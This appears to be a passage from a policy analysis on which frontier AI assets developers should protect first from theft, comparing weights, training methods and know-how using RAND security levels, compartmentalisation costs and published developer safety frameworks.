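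Katzke and Futerman's second assumption may not describe China. Lohn told the commission that China blocked American AI services and had not bought the advanced chips that Washington had allowed it to buy since late 2025. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide its survival would probably have bought them. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the United States would then have no reason to race either.

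## Which assets to protect first: expert judgement and security standards

To decide what to protect first, a developer needs to know, for each asset, what a thief would have to supply, how soon the theft would bring a benefit, how long that benefit would last, and how hard the asset is to guard. The table's entries for weights and training recipes are based on measurements and worked examples, while those for chip designs and staff know-how are rougher judgements.

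| Asset | What the thief must supply | Time until useful | Shelf life | How hard to guard | Closest past target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips, inference software, a few engineers | Days to weeks | About six months for a thief six months behind | Easier than most: one huge file on a few servers | The NSA's stolen exploit |
| Training recipe | A large cluster, data, an experienced team | Several months, because the thief must train a model | About seven months, or longer if the thief can improve it | Hard: in code, documents and people's heads | The plans of the atomic bomb |
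| Single insight | Anything from one running model to a large cluster | Days for a prompting trick, months for a pre-training method | Weeks to years | Very hard: it may fit in a sentence | One production step, as in the Stasi's files on chemicals |
| Code | Similar hardware, engineers to adapt it | Hours for scaffolding, weeks or more for training code | Until something better is public | Hard: many engineers need it every day | The manual for the KW-7 cipher machine |
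| Chip designs | A factory that can make the chip | Probably years | Probably several years | Moderate: fewer people need them | Drawings of a jet engine |
| Staff know-how | Colleagues and equipment for the expert to work with | Weeks to months after hiring | As long as the field works in the same way | Hardest: people can leave legally | The Chinese tea makers who went to India |
| Model outputs | A good base model, some compute, skilled staff | Weeks | Months, after which the copier needs answers from a better model | Impossible to keep secret, because customers buy them | Product samples, such as the Stasi's memory chip |

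No asset ranks first in every column. A thief needs the least to make use of stolen weights, but they lose value as the thief's own models improve. Know-how can last for years, but it is of little use to a country with no laboratory for the expert to work in. Security specialists have worked mostly on how to guard each asset, and two RAND studies describe their views in detail.

### Five levels of security for weights

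RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave two reasons for starting with weights. Weights combine everything that makes a model expensive, including compute, data and research, so a thief who has them can avoid those expenses. They are also easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to remember and which many researchers need to know. Most people who use a model, even inside the company, never need to read the weight file.

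The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways a thief could get closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each vector. They thought a capable state could probably use eight that amateurs, criminals and insiders probably could not.

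Each security level should stop one class of attacker. The last column below comes from the second study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the same five classes and added protections for insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation, at most | How staff share insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Freely, on systems with ordinary security |
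| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | By custom, only with people who need them |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | In formal compartments with access lists and monitoring |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | In compartments with separate encryption keys |
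| 5 | The top states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | In separate buildings, with nobody in more than one top compartment |

Level 2 requires the company to keep the weights on servers and off employees' laptops. It does not include a programme to detect insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 adds such a programme and lets authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

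The lower levels deserve more confidence than the upper ones. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do, and many with national security experience said that most of the attacks by top states they knew of had never become public. Level 5 is therefore defined modestly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks by top states.

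Many of these protections are practical because the weights file is so large. In 2025 DeepSeek's whole service produced 168 billion tokens of answers in a day, or about 670 gigabytes of text at four bytes a token. The file for its later V4-Pro model is larger, at 865 gigabytes. So if a data centre's outgoing connections carry only customers' text, a limit on traffic leaves little room for a copy of the weights. Developers have to move weights between sites and load new versions, so they need a separate, closely watched route for that.

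### Why the same defences do not work for insights

An engineer could explain an insight such as the most valuable improvement in *DAPO* in one sentence over dinner. RAND's first study examined five settings where a developer has to protect weights, from the training cluster to a customer's own premises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could not do the same for insights, because insights have no fixed location.

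Their study, which RAND published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors. They count 38 as carried over from the earlier study and six as new, and most of the new ones involve what people say or what others can see and hear. The two sets of 38 don't match exactly; for example, the newer list has no separate entry for distillation, which the 2024 study included. The protections for insights are in addition to those for weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the insights.

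The evidence came mainly from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Of the 20 experts, ten attended in person and ten took part separately. The study lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence and three under hardware security, but only one under AI research. A panel with this background is well placed to judge how a secret might leak, but not how much a rival would gain from it. The researchers later collected comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These comments may have corrected some mistakes, but they did not add a judgement of how valuable the secrets would be to a rival.

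The study describes what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker. It does not rank insights by value and leaves developers to decide which ones deserve the effort. It does list properties that could help them decide, such as how many employees need the insight, whether outsiders can detect it from the product, and how easily it carries over to other models.

The experts worried most about people. They thought employees who talk too freely, at conferences or among friends, were a major risk that technical controls could not remove. They also thought even amateurs could use several methods of attack that depend on the company's own mistakes, such as a badly configured system. A developer can therefore protect its insights from many attackers by getting ordinary security right, without changing how its researchers work.

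### What compartments cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation to stop stronger attackers. A company divides its secrets into groups and gives each employee access only to the groups their work requires. In their invented example, Dr Chen, who chooses a company's training data, wants to know how well another team's secret recipe works with different kinds of data.

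Without compartments, a colleague pastes the complete recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Chen gets her answer at once, but anyone who breaks into one of their accounts can read the recipe too. At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3 the person in charge of the recipe's compartment has to authorise the summary, which leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 4 two people must approve it, and the company marks Chen's copy so that it can trace a leak. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the summary inside a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on a storage device.

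A summary is enough for Chen if she has asked the right question, but researchers also learn from things they weren't looking for, and a summary leaves out most of those. Restricting access also means fewer people can catch one another's mistakes. The random-number bug in SmolLM3's training might have lasted even longer if fewer engineers had been able to read the code.

Dividing researchers into compartments limits what a spy can learn, but it also limits which colleagues can discuss their work. Suppose a company splits 1,000 researchers and its secrets equally among five compartments. A spy in one compartment can learn only a fifth of the secrets, but about four-fifths of all pairs of colleagues can no longer talk freely about their work. With ten compartments, the spy can learn a tenth of the secrets, and nine-tenths of the pairs are cut off. Most pairs of researchers in a large company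 never need to talk, so the loss depends on whether managers can draw the boundaries between teams that seldom work together. This is particularly hard in AI, where the right data depend on the architecture and both depend on the chips.

AI tools make it harder to keep information in separate compartments. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show employees material from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. At level 4 the company therefore bans assistants that run on outside servers. It would presumably also have to give each compartment its own agents, with access to only part of the company's knowledge. Lohn told Congress's commission that companies are writing down their know-how so that agents can use it, which makes this restriction a bigger sacrifice.

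At level 5, researchers with access to the most sensitive insights could not work remotely, would need permission to travel to some places and might have to live on site. The workshop's experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures are worth it, though they largely agreed on the facts. Neither side denied that strong security is costly or that weaker security would fail against a state. People with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms and similar physical measures, which former intelligence staff mostly thought essential. An estimate of how much the insights are worth to a thief would settle the argument, but the study does not provide one.

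### Weights first or methods first

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for protecting methods first. Part of his argument was that the most important weights did not exist yet, but researchers were already working out the methods that would produce them. If a developer waits until it has a dangerous model to improve its security, a rival may already have those methods.

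Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can reuse a stolen method on every later model. This is a second reason to protect methods first, though they do not draw that conclusion. Both reasons apply mainly to thieves with enough chips and engineers to train a leading model.

Brundage (2025), in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, favours protecting weights first. "Security doomers" is his joking name for people who think that developers can't stop a sophisticated state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He takes their case seriously. An attacker has to succeed only once, and the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. No leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its speed to improve security would lose its lead, and its researchers might leave. Many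 of those researchers are not American citizens, so requiring a security clearance for everyone could destroy the advantage the clearances were meant to protect.

Brundage would protect fewer assets, but protect them very well. He thinks most algorithmic secrets would cost too much to guard, since anyone can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two, but that some are worth guarding for a while. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly.

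He wants to make stealing weights much more expensive than training an equivalent model. By RAND's figures, level 4 should stop most operations that cost up to $10 million, so a thief would need a more expensive one, which could cost up to $1 billion. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a thief able to train such a model might well have preferred to do that. But training cost is the wrong measure for a thief who has no cluster to train on, or for one in a hurry, who may pay a great deal to have the model months sooner.

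Brundage also argues that secrets matter only because they help someone make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and that most chips run models rather than train them. The claim about chips may be true of AI chips in general, but Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their own compute for experiments, where a stolen method would help.

The cost of protecting methods can exceed the benefit surprisingly quickly. For a rival six months behind, a stolen recipe was worth about 14 lag-months in the earlier example, and stolen weights 18. (A lag-month is a lag one month shorter for one month.) If compartments slow the leader's progress by a fraction *s*, the rival gains *s* months on it every month. After *t* months the leader has given up

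lag-months lost = *s* × *t*² ÷ 2

A 20 percent slowdown amounts to 0.2 × 12² ÷ 2, or 14.4 lag-months, in the first year, about as much as the theft. A 5 percent slowdown amounts to 3.6 in the first year but reaches 14.4 by the end of the second. This comparison assumes that the compartments prevent exactly one theft that was otherwise certain. They help more if the rival would steal repeatedly, and less if some secrets leak anyway or if the company has close competitors at home, since all of them gain on it while it slows down.

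Strict protection of weights slows research less, because most researchers can work through an interface. But some of the technology needed for that protection is unfinished. Confidential computing, for example, uses special hardware to shield data and software even while a chip is processing them. Brundage reported that the versions available in 2025 could not handle commercial-size models, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers.

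The problem still ranked high a year later in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. None of the top ten was specifically about training methods.

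This is weaker support for putting weights first than it seems, because the same few people produced much of the research. Sella Nevo is an author of this paper and of both RAND studies. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. But no survey of people who train frontier models has yet compared the value of methods with that of weights.

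### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies that link a model's abilities to the protection it needs, and all three have named weights as something to protect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers use security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 to protect the weights of future models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that alone. For the weapons risk, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures. An earlier policy shows that Anthropic aimed the security part of those measures at non-state attackers trying to steal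 weights.

Anthropic also plans ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. That could help protect methods as well as weights. The policy names training methods as a sensitive detail that Anthropic may redact from its published risk reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists a broader set of critical assets, including "model weights, training data, and customer data". The measures for unreleased weights include encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and during development if a model reaches "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote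 its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls on the company to say which attackers it expects to withstand and which it does not. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may yet do this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raises security for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2, so it targets roughly the attackers that RAND's level 3 should stop. When it updated an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that weights need special protection because anyone who has them can remove most of a model's safeguards.

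The safety policies concentrate on weights because the companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A terrorist could use a model without its safeguards but could not use a training recipe. The emphasis on weights is therefore poor evidence that developers think their methods are worth less. They have a commercial reason to guard their methods even without a safety policy.

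Even the firmest commitments do not promise protection against the most capable thieves. Anthropic treats level 4 as a goal for the industry, and Google DeepMind does not claim that its new standard for misuse would stop a leading state. Outsiders also cannot tell from a policy whether the defences work, though answers to Khanna's letters about attempted weight thefts would help.

### Priorities for three kinds of thief

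A developer doesn't have to protect everything to the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. The right choice depends on who the thief is.

A criminal group can run a stolen model on one rented server but cannot train its own, so weights are the first asset to protect, especially those of models that are good at hacking. Level 3 is the natural minimum, since it covers both criminal syndicates and the employees they might bribe. Such a group could not use a frontier training recipe directly, though it could sell one to a government. It could directly use a cheap method for making public models better at hacking or designing weapons. The study suggests that developers could keep insights about dangerous abilities separate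 from general AI insights, and such a small compartment would disrupt few researchers.

Defending against states with little AI industry requires the same order of priorities but stronger security, because these states may be far better at stealing technology than at using it. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, enough for dozens of operations of the size that level 4 is meant to stop. Such a state could use stolen weights for espionage or sabotage with a modest number of chips, but it could do almost nothing with a frontier training recipe or a chip design. Money spent on protecting training methods from these states is therefore mostly wasted, unless they might pass the methods to an ally.

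The choice is harder when the thief is a state with leading laboratories, which in practice means China. If its best developer is six months behind and has about 60 percent of the leader's compute, the estimated values of the weights and the recipe are too close to separate. If it has only a tenth of the leader's compute, the weights are worth much more than the recipe. The weights are also worth more if the stolen model can do research, or if its developer has withheld it from the public so that nobody can distil it. Because protecting weights takes less research time than protecting methods, it makes sense to bring the weights to level 4 first and then add strict protection for a short list of methods.

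Any method on that list should work at the rival's scale, be invisible from outside and be unlikely to occur to anyone else soon. Few methods will meet all three criteria. There was little point in guarding the general idea behind o1 once OpenAI had released it, because several companies had reasoning models within months. An unpublished way to keep the training of such models stable might still have qualified. Most other methods could stay at level 2 or 3, where compartments cause less disruption.

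For a rival company in the same country, methods matter more than weights, because it already has the chips and staff and could hardly offer customers a stolen model without getting caught. The easiest way for it to get those methods is to hire people who know them. Level 2 includes procedures for departing employees, but a developer keeps its know-how mainly by being a place where researchers want to stay.

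A company can't sell a model's outputs and keep them secret, so the defence against distillation is to watch for suspicious accounts, as the three American agencies advised. Chip designs need strong protection mainly against states that have an advanced chip factory or can hire one.

Developers also have to decide early. Secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers can take years to set up, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures at levels 4 and 5 would need the government's help. A frontier model stays ahead of free ones for less than a year, so a company that starts this work only when it has a model worth stealing will finish after most of the model's value to a thief is gone.
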